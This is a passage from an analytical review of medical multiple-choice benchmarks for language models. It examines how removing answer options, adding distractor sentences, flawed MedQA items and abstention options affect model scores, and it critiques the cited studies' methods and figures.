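| Listing all true statements | Polish | 73.6% | 47.8% | 25.8 |
| Listing all correct answers | English | 74.4% | 47.0% | 27.3 |
| Listing all correct answers | Polish | 77.0% | 48.7% | 28.3 |

These drops are large, but the altered questions also require more knowledge. One of them has three statements about complications of chemotherapy, of which 1 and 2 are true. The original options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". Someone who knows that statement 3 is false can rule out three of the options, and knowing that statement 1 is true then leaves only "1, 2", so they never have to judge statement 2. Without the options, they have to judge all three statements correctly. If a test-taker judges each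 statement correctly 90% of the time, removing the options lowers the chance of a correct answer by 8 points, from 81% (0.9 × 0.9) to 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even though the test-taker's knowledge is the same.

The loss grows with the number of statements and with the test-taker's uncertainty about each one. It could explain much of the drop in accuracy in the table, though the calculation doesn't show how much. Formatting may explain some of the rest, since a reply gets credit only if the whole list is right.

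### Taking the options away

In their memorization study, Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the twelve models the MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets questions without the options. The models had to write an answer, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether it matched the answer key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least 23 points. The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, lost the most, with drops of 40.0 and 37.6 points.

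Removing the options also changed the ranking. MedGemma 27B was about one point ahead of the general model Mistral Large 3 with options but almost nine points behind without them. Smaller models fell further behind larger ones from the same developer, with the average gap growing from 10.1 to 13.4 points.

Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on the options. MedGemma 27B, MedGemma 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B may also have done worse without options because they reasoned less before answering. In their tests, MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and about 180 without, counting both the prompt and the reply. MedGemma 4B's count fell about as steeply, and that of Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the third-largest loss of accuracy, fell from about 5,700 to 530. No other model's count fell by as large a factor. The multiple-choice figures include PubMedQA's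 long abstracts, but those cannot explain a ninefold difference.

Cocchieri and colleagues also removed the options and got very different results. Three models appear in both studies, and the table compares two of them.

| Model | Study | With options | Without options | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Nananukul and Kejriwal | 84.0% | 56.8% | −27 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Cocchieri and colleagues | 87.1% | 83.3% | −4 |
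| MedGemma 4B | Nananukul and Kejriwal | 78.8% | 38.8% | −40 |
| MedGemma 4B | Cocchieri and colleagues | 64.6% | 69.9% | +5 |

One model lost 40 points in one study and gained 5 in the other. The two studies drew on overlapping benchmarks, so the model's medical knowledge cannot explain the difference. The choice of questions, the grading and the amount of reasoning are more likely causes.

### Does a lower score mean that the knowledge was missing?

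Some questions make little sense without their options. The aneuploidy question from the first section asks which "of the following" ultrasound findings has the strongest association with abnormal chromosomes. Without the list, a model could reasonably name a heart defect, which was not one of the four options. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept such questions. Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword each question to stand alone and drop those that could not. This removed more than a quarter of MedMCQA but only 14 of the 1,273 MedQA questions. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, accuracy on MedQA fell by an average of almost 29 points, so questions that depend on their options cannot explain most of that fall unless GPT-4.1 kept many that it should have dropped.

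Grading probably matters more. Nananukul and Kejriwal's grader accepted a reply only if it gave the same answer as the key. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of its decisions and agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. The grader therefore seems to have applied its rule well, but such a strict rule can still reject an answer that is medically sound or slightly less specific than the key.

Cocchieri and colleagues used a more lenient rule. Their grader saw the original options, which the tested model had not seen, and matched each reply to the closest one. If none was close, a second model checked whether the reply was correct anyway. Human reviewers agreed with 95.5% of the 300 matches they checked. The rule credits valid alternatives, but it can also credit a vague reply that happens to be closest to the right option. It may therefore overstate the models' medical knowledge, which the strict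 rule probably understates.

An AI grader can also accept too many answers. For the Polish exams, Lasik and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts with those of medical experts on 743 answers. The experts accepted 220 and the model accepted 270. Their agreement was 0.65 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a review of disagreements, AI graders tended to overlook invented medical terms and errors in extra material. They also tended to reject answers based on a valid but unintended reading of the question, which the experts usually accepted. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% on the open questions and 75.1% on the full exams with options, but the two sets contain different questions, since Lasik and colleagues had removed those that depended on their options from the open set.

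Even with perfect questions and grading, scores should fall somewhat when the answer options are removed, because a model can no longer guess among them. A model that knows 76.4% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores 82.3%. The loss of lucky guesses could therefore account for about 6 of the 31 points that models lost in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study.

Recalling an answer is also harder than recognising it. A student may fail to recall the name of a rare enzyme but recognise it in a list, or may find an answer by ruling out three diseases that do not fit. Both take medical knowledge. A lower score without options shows that the model needed the list, but not whether it used the list to recognise the answer, rule out diseases or exploit a clue in the wording. The score without options is still more relevant to a doctor who wants a diagnosis and has no list to offer.

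Answer options help human students too. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, describe multiple-choice exams as susceptible to cueing, in which the options prompt the answer. *Identifying academic success and underperformance* adds that very short written answers remove cueing and guessing, and tend to distinguish better between strong and weak students.

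Medical educators disagree about how much the answer format matters. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* cites one review that concluded the format affects what an exam measures less than people tend to think. It also cites researchers who argue that students can learn to pick the right option without understanding the topic in depth. The three studies of language models do not report how people did on the altered questions, so their results cannot show whether models depend on options more than medical students do.

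### Irrelevant sentences

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) leaves the answer options unchanged and instead adds an irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question to create MedDistractQA. The added sentence uses a medical term from one of the wrong options. In a question about a viral infection, for example, the patient jokes that a mystery novel has a plot "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". The joke led GPT-4o to choose a virus with single-stranded DNA, which was wrong.

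Accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Commercial models lost about 4% on average and general open models about 11%. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones generally lost less, so current models may do better.

This experiment tests robustness, and a lower score does not necessarily indicate an artifact in MedQA. The added sentence is a false clue that could mislead a model even if the original test had no flaws. However, exam writers rarely include a detail without a reason, so a model trained on many exam questions could learn to treat every sentence as a clue. The experiment does not separate the effect of this habit from ordinary confusion.

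## What do missing figures and wrong answer keys do to the score?

Some benchmark questions have no sound answer because a figure is missing, the wording is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. In a review of the MedQA test set, physicians judged about 7% of the questions unfit for one of these reasons. These flaws lowered one strong model's score by about two points. They can also raise scores, because models often give the answer in the key even when a question seems unanswerable.

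### Copying an exam bank

When the MedQA team copied its questions from exam-preparation sites, it kept only the text. On the original site, a question may come with an X-ray, a graph or a heart tracing. The MedQA copy may still refer to a photograph that "is shown", or it may not mention an image.

The standard version of MedQA still has the 2020 text, so it also preserves errors that the sites it was copied from have since corrected. Correcting them in the benchmark would make new scores less comparable with old ones.

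### Checking o1's mistakes

Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, measured how much missing figures and wrong answer keys lowered one model's score. In January 2025, they gave the 1,273 MedQA test questions to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. It got 63 wrong, for an accuracy of 95.1%. They then compared each of the 63 questions with the version on its original site.

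| What they found | Questions | Share of o1's errors |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary figure is missing | 14 | 22% |
| The wording is ambiguous, and the site has since corrected it | 12 | 19% |
| Neither problem | 37 | 59% |

One of the 14 questions with a missing figure is about a woman in intensive care who is short of breath. It asks for the cause of her symptoms and refers to a graph that compares the pressure and volume in her heart with normal values. The options include a leaking valve, a stiff heart wall and a weak heartbeat. All three can cause shortness of breath, so the reader needs the graph to choose among them.

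Another question describes a woman with heartburn, a chronic cough and hand pain that gets worse in winter. The original included a chest scan showing widespread scarring of the lungs. The stem doesn't mention the scan, so a reader of the MedQA version cannot tell that it is missing.

The ambiguous questions include one about a three-month-old girl who coughs and struggles to breathe while feeding. Her doctor hears a heart murmur, and the question asks what the likely cause is associated with. The options are a deletion on chromosome 22 (the recorded answer), a deletion on chromosome 7, lithium exposure in the womb, and alcohol exposure in the womb. Both the chromosome 22 deletion and alcohol exposure can cause heart defects, and the MedQA version gives little reason to prefer one over the other. The site later added the sentence "Tetany is noted when taking the blood pressure." Tetany, a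 muscle spasm that low calcium can cause, is a typical sign of the chromosome 22 deletion but not of alcohol exposure.

A correction can also change the likely cause of a symptom. In another question, a 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease keeps losing things and has bacteria in her urine. In the MedQA version, her forgetfulness could be new confusion from an infection, which a doctor would treat. The corrected version attributes it to her known dementia, which supports the recorded answer that she needs no treatment.

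For the other 37 questions, two of the researchers read o1's reasoning and classified the errors. In 11 cases, o1 had misjudged which details mattered. In one of these, it focused on a man's asbestos exposure and overlooked his weight loss and decades of heavy smoking. Another 11 errors concerned treatment, nine concerned diagnosis, and six concerned ethics or statistics. Three other models answered between 38% and 49% of the 37 questions correctly, so most were probably answerable. Some may still be flawed, because the audit could not detect a wrong answer that the exam site had never corrected.

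Without the 26 flawed questions, o1 answered 1,210 of 1,247 correctly, or 97.0%. This overstates o1's accuracy because Liu and colleagues checked only the questions it got wrong, so any flawed question it answered "correctly" still counts as a success.

The corrected score is also unsuitable for comparing models. Suppose another model also got 63 questions wrong, but only 13 of those were among the 26 flawed questions. Removing the 26 would leave it with 50 errors in 1,247 questions, a score of 96.0%. The two models would tie on the full test, but o1 would lead by about one percentage point after the correction, only because the researchers audited its errors and not the other model's.

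### Relabelling the whole test

Someone has to review the whole test to find flawed questions that a model answered correctly. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, did this for MedQA when they tested Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini. They recruited 18 primary care physicians in the US. At least three reviewed each question, spending about four minutes on average.

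The physicians first saw the question and its options without the answer key and selected every option they considered right. They also noted whether the question referred to missing information, such as a figure or a lab result, and whether having it would change their answer. They then saw the recorded answer and could revise their own. The researchers counted a label error (a wrong answer key) when a physician's final choice excluded the recorded answer. They counted a question as ambiguous when the final choice included more than one option.

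The physicians often disagreed, so the results depend on how the researchers combined their votes. For each question, they drew three ratings at random, allowing repeats, and applied either a unanimous or a majority vote. They repeated this 1,000 times. If two out of three physicians flagged a question, a unanimous vote would flag it 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3) and a majority vote 74% of the time. The published shares are averages over these draws, so they don't correspond to a fixed list of bad questions.

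| Flaw (unanimous vote) | Share of the test | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 |
| Wrong answer key | 2.9% | 37 |
| More than one acceptable answer | 0.7% | 9 |
| Total | 7.4% | 94 |

Removing questions with missing figures or wrong answer keys raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%. Removing questions by majority vote cut up to 20.9% of the test and raised accuracy to 92.9%.

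The true share of wrong answer keys could be higher or lower than 2.9%. The physicians' answers to the same question overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the key, and by about 75% afterwards. Some had probably recognised their own mistakes, but others may have deferred to the key, which would hide errors in it. On the other hand, a primary care physician may have rejected a correct answer in an unfamiliar specialty.

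The relabelling gives a rough estimate of how much the 97.0% overstates o1's accuracy. If the 94 unfit questions include the 26 from the audit and none of the other 37 that o1 got wrong, removing all 94 would leave 37 errors in 1,179 questions, an accuracy of 96.9%. Under these assumptions, the flawed questions that o1 answered "correctly" raise its score by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points.

### Other benchmarks

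For the Medmarks suite, Warner and colleagues had a practising physician review samples from four benchmarks. One unanswerable MedQA question about a woman's nails refers to a missing photograph, and another asks for the next step in treating chest pain based on a missing heart tracing. A third begins "Please refer to the summary above", but there is no summary.

The MedMCQA sample had other problems. One question asks which blade angle is right for a dental procedure, but its options are just "A", "B", "C" and "D", which may be labels from a missing picture. Another begins "Blockers are indicated in". The physician assumed this meant beta-blockers, so the Greek letter may have disappeared when someone copied the text. Warner and colleagues do not report how many of the reviewed questions were faulty, so these examples don't show how common such flaws are.

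An answer key can also be incomplete. One question in CareQA, another set of healthcare exam questions, describes a diabetic patient with an infected swelling near the anus and requires a choice between surgery and antibiotics. The reviewing physician thought the patient needed both.

Faulty questions may be one reason PubMedQA scores have barely changed since 2023. The physician's examples include "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?", which is not a meaningful question. It looks like the output of the program that PubMedQA's makers used to turn ordinary titles into questions for an artificial training set. If so, it may not affect test scores.

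Some indirect evidence comes from GPT-OSS, a family of open models with adjustable reasoning effort. More reasoning improved its scores on almost every multiple-choice or similar benchmark in Medmarks, but not on PubMedQA. Questionable labels could explain this, because more reasoning does not help a model predict an arbitrary answer, but so could an unclear boundary between "yes" and "maybe".

Flawed questions can also become more concentrated when researchers build a harder test from questions that models get wrong. On MedQA, 41% of o1's errors were on flawed questions, although only about 7% of all the questions were flawed. For *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) selected questions that fewer than half of their models had answered correctly. Four medical students checked the candidates, and the team removed 21: five with wrong answers,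 five with too little clinical context and 11 with little clinical relevance. The final benchmark has 862 questions. Given the o1 audit, 21 seems low, and some flawed questions may remain. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the full MedQA test but 32.2% on the hard selection. Flawed questions could explain part of that drop.

### Right answers to unanswerable questions

Removing the questions with missing information did not significantly change Med-Gemini's accuracy. The model must therefore have answered roughly nine out of ten of them correctly, about the same as for the rest. The published scores imply an accuracy of just over 80% on all the unfit questions.

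Luck cannot explain such a high score. Many of the questions may not need the missing figure, because the patient's history is enough for a good guess. This also happens when researchers remove images on purpose. The model's answer may also come from cues in the options or from its training text. Med-Gemini had the further advantages of fine-tuning on the MedQA training questions and web search, which could have found the original page with the figure or the answer.

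Memory could help a model even when the exam site has changed the question. A model that has read the corrected question about the infant has seen the sentence about tetany, so it may give the recorded answer to the MedQA version, which lacks that evidence. A model that knows the same medicine but has never seen the page would have to guess.

A rough calculation suggests that top models get some of their marks by remembering questions or using cues. A model that knew all the relevant medicine but did neither would lose 2.9 points on questions with wrong keys. If it guessed at random whenever information was missing, it would lose about 2.9 more (three quarters of 3.8). It would lose another 0.4 or so if it got half of the ambiguous questions wrong, leaving a score of about 94%. Yet thirteen models scored above 95% on Vals AI's sample of MedQA questions. This is probably partly because the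 physicians flagged many questions that a model can answer from the text, and partly because the models find the recorded answers in some other way.

In the o1 audit, neither o1 nor o3-mini mentioned a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26 flawed questions. GPT-5.2 Pro, a later model, did slightly better, flagging five missing figures and one ambiguity. The researchers tested it only on flawed questions, so they could not tell how often it would wrongly flag a sound one. Some questions, such as the one with the unmentioned chest scan, gave no sign that a figure was missing.

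Since declining earns no marks on these benchmarks, a model has no reason to report the problem. On the 48 questions with missing information, random guessing would earn about 12 marks, or 0.9 points on the whole test. A model that gave the recorded answer nine times out of ten would earn about 43 marks, or 3.4 points. A model that correctly pointed out the missing figures would therefore rank below both of these if all three did equally well on everything else. (Some scoring rules give credit for abstention, and a later section covers them.)

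### Rankings near the ceiling

Flawed questions can change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores, because some models may lose more marks than others. Models differ in what they have memorized, which cues they use and how readily they guess. The following invented example uses the 94 questions that physicians judged unfit.

| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,179 sound questions | 98% (1,155 correct) | 97% (1,144 correct) |
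| 94 unfit questions | 60% (56 correct) | 80% (75 correct) |
| All 1,273 questions | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Model A is better on the sound questions, but Model B gets the higher score. One of two equally good models could also score higher than the other by chance. If each model has an 80% chance of matching the key on each unfit question, luck on those 94 questions alone can move its score by about 0.6 points in either direction.

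Differences of this size matter on a saturated benchmark. The top thirteen models on the Vals AI leaderboard were all within 1.5 points of one another, which is 30 of the benchmark's 2,000 questions. If the physicians' 7.4% rate of unfit questions also applies to that sample, about 148 of its questions are unfit, roughly five times the gap between first and thirteenth place.

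## Do models decline when no listed answer is right or key facts are missing?

When no listed answer is right, language models often pick a wrong one instead of declining. GPT-5.2 did this on about half of a set of difficult cases from the JAMA medical journals. Models also tend to answer when a question leaves out a fact a doctor would need. Some of these failures are the models' fault, but others occur because the tests expect models to reject options a doctor might accept.

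### What exams take for granted

Every MedQA and MedMCQA question has its right answer among the options, apart from accidental flaws like those in the previous section. Training can teach models to rely on this. MedMCQA alone has more than 180,000 training questions, and a model trained on them gets credit only for choosing a listed option.

Guaranteeing that one listed answer is right also makes the questions easier, because a model can choose by comparing or eliminating options without judging whether its choice is good enough. In practice, a doctor who has ruled out three diagnoses cannot assume that a fourth is right.

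Suppose a question describes a child with a harmless heart murmur and asks what the doctor should do next. The right answer is to reassure the parents. If that answer is not listed, a model that can work it out should reject all the options. If the answer is listed but the model cannot identify it, the model should express uncertainty. If the question leaves out how the murmur sounds, so that nobody could tell whether it is harmless, the model should identify the missing fact. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others.

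It is easy to confuse a model's lack of knowledge with a question that lacks a key fact or a correct option. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a question about what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. A model trained to abstain chose "I Don't Know" because, according to its written reasoning, the question lacked context. The paper presents this as a correct abstention, but the recorded answer was among the options, and the model may have lacked the knowledge to choose it.

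### Replacing the right answer

Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed a way to separate reasoning from memorization in multiple-choice tests in *None of the Others*. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to MedQA in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the right answer in 100 questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this option was now correct. Six models answered the original and modified versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

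| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points | Net loss of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | 26 |

The last column counts the right answers each model lost, though the paper's text describes it as the number of wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1, for example, lost 6 right answers, going from 63 to 57, but got 11 of the 68 altered questions wrong. The text also attributes the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to different models than the paper's table does. The figures above come from the table.

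With 68 questions, a score near 60% has a sampling error of about 12 points in either direction, so the ranking of the models in the middle is uncertain. The larger drops are far too large to be due to chance. Scores dropped least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

The experiment shows that these models did worse on the altered questions, but not why. Bedi and colleagues take the decline as a sign of pattern matching. They argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning stays the same. However, a model can answer the original question by finding the best option, while the altered one also requires it to decide that the best remaining option is not good enough.

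All six models are now old, but the newer GPT-5-mini also did worst on this kind of change in the ReMedQA study described earlier.

### Missing answers and unanswerable questions

Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, tested twelve models on MetaMedQA, a benchmark for metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge. Models give a confidence score with each answer. The benchmark also measures how often they recognise that the right answer is missing (missing-answer recall) and how often they recognise that a question cannot be answered (unknown recall). All twelve models showed serious weaknesses, including confident answers to questions with no right option.

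*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test on 1,373 questions with a small older model and a much stronger one.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Missing-answer recall | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unknown recall | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 was better on every measure. Its average confidence was 6 points above its accuracy, compared with 23 points for GPT-4.1 nano. Its confidence also better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 58% for GPT-4.1 nano, where chance would give 50%. Even so, GPT-5.5 failed to notice about a third of the time when the right answer was missing and nearly half the time when the question was unanswerable, and its average confidence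 was still high when it was wrong.

The reanalysis argues that these are separate abilities. The figures give this some support, because GPT-4.1 nano did better on unanswerable questions than on missing answers, while GPT-5.5 did worse on them. But two models from one company are too few to establish it, and all the abilities improved together. The comparison does show that the weaknesses of 2025 were not fixed properties of language models.

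### The humility deficit

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these experiments. It tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and JAMA Clinical Challenges, which are real specialist cases followed by the question "What would you do next?" Fifteen open models answered 1,200 questions from each dataset, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answered 400.

In one version, the model saw the right answer and up to three wrong ones (four on MedQA). In another, "None of the above" replaced the right answer. Guo and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the humility deficit:

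humility deficit = accuracy when the answer is present − abstention when it is absent

The table shows results for the JAMA cases with three wrong options. The models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention | Humility deficit in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
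| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 52.5% | 26.0% | 26.5 |

The models abstained 26% of the time on average, close to the 25% expected from random choice. Asking them to reason step by step raised the rate by 2.4 points on the JAMA cases, 4.0 on MedQA and 8.5 on MedMCQA.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the deficit grows with model size. That is true of the Llama and Gemma families on the JAMA cases, but the four Qwen 3 models all have deficits between about 23 and 26 points. GPT-5.2 has a smaller deficit than GPT-4o. In their discussion, Guo and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 has the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but in their tables it has the highest rate on the JAMA cases.

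A small humility deficit also does not prove that a model can recognize when no listed answer is right. A model that guessed at random would score 25% on both versions and have a deficit of zero. On MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 78.2% of the questions without a right answer and answered 62.1% of the others correctly, so its deficit was negative. It may be good at recognizing missing answers, or it may simply tend to choose "None of the above". The deficit does not distinguish between these explanations because the questions with a right answer did not offer that option. A model that chose "None of the above" whenever it was offered would have a perfect abstention rate with no loss of accuracy on the other questions.

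*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, avoids this problem by offering an abstention option in both versions. Researchers can then count how often a model abstains when the correct answer is present and how often it chooses a wrong answer when the correct one is absent.

### Is every remaining option wrong?

Some questions still have a right answer after the original one is replaced with "None of the above". The aneuploidy question from the first section asks for the ultrasound finding with the "highest association". Without cystic hygroma, one of the other three findings has the highest association of those listed, so "None of the above" would be wrong. The JAMA question "What would you do next?" can have the same problem, because a doctor may accept the second-best step when the best one is unavailable.

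Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check for this, and only 68 of their 100 questions remained. They don't say why the other 32 dropped out. Guo and colleagues describe no such check, and they designed their method to run automatically on any set of questions. If the same share of their altered questions had an acceptable option left, a model with perfect medical knowledge would score only about 68%, and GPT-5.2's 50.7% would look much better than it does against a maximum of 100%. The true share is unknown and probably differs between datasets, so nobody can correct the scores this way.

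### "I don't know" and "I need assistance"

Guo and colleagues also varied the wording of the abstention option. They tested each wording separately, alongside three wrong options, on the JAMA cases without a right answer. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" just over 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Most of the other models also chose "None of the above" most often and "I need assistance" least often. When there was only one wrong option, models chose "I need assistance" 36% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random choice.

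Guo and colleagues treat the three options as equivalent because all of them avoid a wrong answer, and suggest that models abstain less when the wording gives them less authority. However, "None of the above" describes the list, and it is true whenever the right answer is missing. A model that knows the right treatment and sees that it is missing would be wrong to say "I don't know", because that option describes the model's own knowledge. The lower rate for "I don't know" could therefore reflect overconfidence, a literal reading of the option, or both.

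In a further test, the models could choose one of three wrong answers, "None of the above" or "I don't know". The prompt told them to use "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they were not certain. They almost never chose "I don't know".

| Dataset | Chose "I don't know" | Chose a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 8% | 63% |
| MedQA | 9% | 52% |
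| JAMA cases | 5% | 71% |

GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. It gave wrong answers far more often than that, when it could have declined instead.

Adding an "I don't know" option led only four of the 17 models to choose both the wrong options and "None of the above" less often on the JAMA cases. Guo and colleagues had expected it to draw some answers away from both. Some of the other models chose "None of the above" more often, and some, including GPT-5.2, chose wrong options more often.

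Adding an "I don't know" option increased wrong choices in some tests and reduced them in others, so the paper's summary is too general in stating that it increases them. For GPT-5.2, wrong choices rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. When it reasoned step by step, they fell by 6 on the JAMA cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. With 400 questions, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about 5 points in either direction, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. Wrong choices changed much more for four small models on MedMCQA and MedQA, rising by 10% to 30% with step-by-step reasoning and falling sharply without it. The extra option clearly affects some models, but these results are not enough to predict the direction.

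### Removing a key fact

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models notice missing information. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, uses five-option MedQA questions and 1,000 questions from the exam-preparation company AMBOSS. GPT-4.1 mini listed the key facts in each question, chose the one whose loss would do most to hide the answer, and rewrote the question without it. Each question has four variants:

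| | No abstention option | Abstention option added |
|---|---|---|
| Complete question | original | tests whether the option alone changes the answer |
| Key fact removed | tests the effect of the missing fact | tests whether the model abstains when it should |

The original right answer stays on the list in all four. Removing a key fact does not always make a question unanswerable, so human annotators reviewed a sample. They judged that a doctor would defer, ask for more information or order tests in 38 of 49 cases. When Qwen models could abstain, they did so in 5 of those 38 cases and in 2 of the other 11. Most of their abstentions were appropriate, but they failed to abstain in 33 cases that called for it. The sample is small and the results cover only one family of models.

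The instructions may have led models that followed them closely to guess instead of abstaining. They said that only one option was correct and asked the models to make their "best effort" to select it, even when one of the options was to abstain.

### Prediction sets

Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty with prediction sets, which list all the options a model has not ruled out. The method, conformal prediction, uses practice questions to set the minimum probability an option needs to be included.

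For example, suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of at least 15% on nine of ten practice questions, and only 4% on the tenth. A threshold of 15% would keep the right answer on the list for those nine questions. The researcher then applies this threshold to new questions.

| New question | A | B | C | D | E | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | A |
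| 2 | 45% | 30% | 17% | 5% | 3% | A, B, C |

The set for question 1 has one option, so the model is confident. The set for question 2 has three, so the model is less certain. If the new questions resemble the practice ones, the sets should contain the right answer about 90% of the time. Machcha and colleagues aimed for this 90%, using 30% of each dataset to find the threshold and the rest for testing. (They also used a second method, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely option downwards.)

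They found that adding an abstention option usually enlarged the prediction sets and, on average, enlarged them far more than removing a key fact did. They took this to mean that the option makes models more uncertain and leads to safer abstention.

### Does an extra option enlarge the set by itself?

Part of the increase comes from having one more option to count. A model that can't distinguish between five options gives each a probability of 20%, and its prediction set contains all five. With a sixth option, each gets 16.7% and the set grows to six, even though the model was already guessing.

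In the experiment, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no worked examples, the MedQA sets of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano grew from exactly 5 options to exactly 6. These sets contained every option before and after the change, so they cannot show a rise in uncertainty.

Removing a key fact doesn't change the number of options, so it has no such effect. The next table gives average set sizes on MedQA for six models prompted without worked examples or a request to reason.

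| Model | Original questions | Abstention option added | Key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.38 | 5.32 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 |
| Phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | 2.54 | 2.95 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 |

Adding an abstention option enlarged the smallest model's set by almost one option, while removing the key fact barely changed it. This is consistent with a model that was mostly guessing. Removing the fact had the larger effect on the last four models, which are more accurate. GPT-4.1's set grew by 0.11 when the option was added and by 0.71 when the fact was removed. The overall finding that an abstention option matters more than missing information therefore does not hold for these models under these prompts.

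The mechanical effect explains only part of the growth, since going from five options to six is an increase of 20% and Qwen2.5 7B's set grew by 41%. This model also chose to abstain on 38% of the complete questions, and its accuracy fell from 54% to 38%. Many of its abstentions probably replaced right answers. When the key fact was missing, it abstained only somewhat more often, on 49% of the questions, so its abstentions were poorly matched to the questions that called for them.

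The abstention rates have a similar weakness as evidence. The rate is zero when there is no abstention option, so adding one can only raise it. To show that abstention became safer, researchers would also need to show that it replaced more wrong answers than right ones.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Machcha and colleagues recommend an explicit abstention option, while Guo and colleagues warn that "I don't know" can increase wrong choices. The two groups studied different questions, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

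| | Machcha and colleagues | Guo and colleagues, "I don't know" test |
|---|---|---|
| Right medical answer listed | yes | no |
| Another way to abstain | none | "None of the above" |
| Missing fact in the question | in half of the variants | none removed |
| Main measures | set size, abstention rate | share of wrong choices |

Both results can be true, because a model's prediction sets can grow while it still chooses wrong answers. The studies mostly agree that the leading models rarely declined to answer. GPT-5.2 almost never chose "I don't know", and the four GPT models in the MedAbstain tables had an abstention rate of 0% throughout.

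The MedAbstain tables contain some support for the warning. Without step-by-step prompts or worked examples, all four GPT models were less accurate on complete MedQA questions when they were allowed to abstain. GPT-4.1 fell from 82.1% to 80.0% and GPT-4.1 nano from 54.0% to 41.0%. If the models never abstained on these questions, the lost points must all be extra wrong answers.

But the zeros may be unreliable. The tables also list 0% for the GPT models on questions without an abstention option, where the open models have a dash, so zero may be a default value. GPT-4.1 nano was close to guessing in some tests, and a model that guesses among six options should pick the abstention option about one time in six. If the software failed to record the GPT models' abstentions, some of the lost points could be abstentions counted as errors. Other entries look wrong too. With step-by-step prompts and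 no worked examples, GPT-4o's MedQA results are identical to the last decimal with and without the key fact.

### Why do models choose a wrong option?

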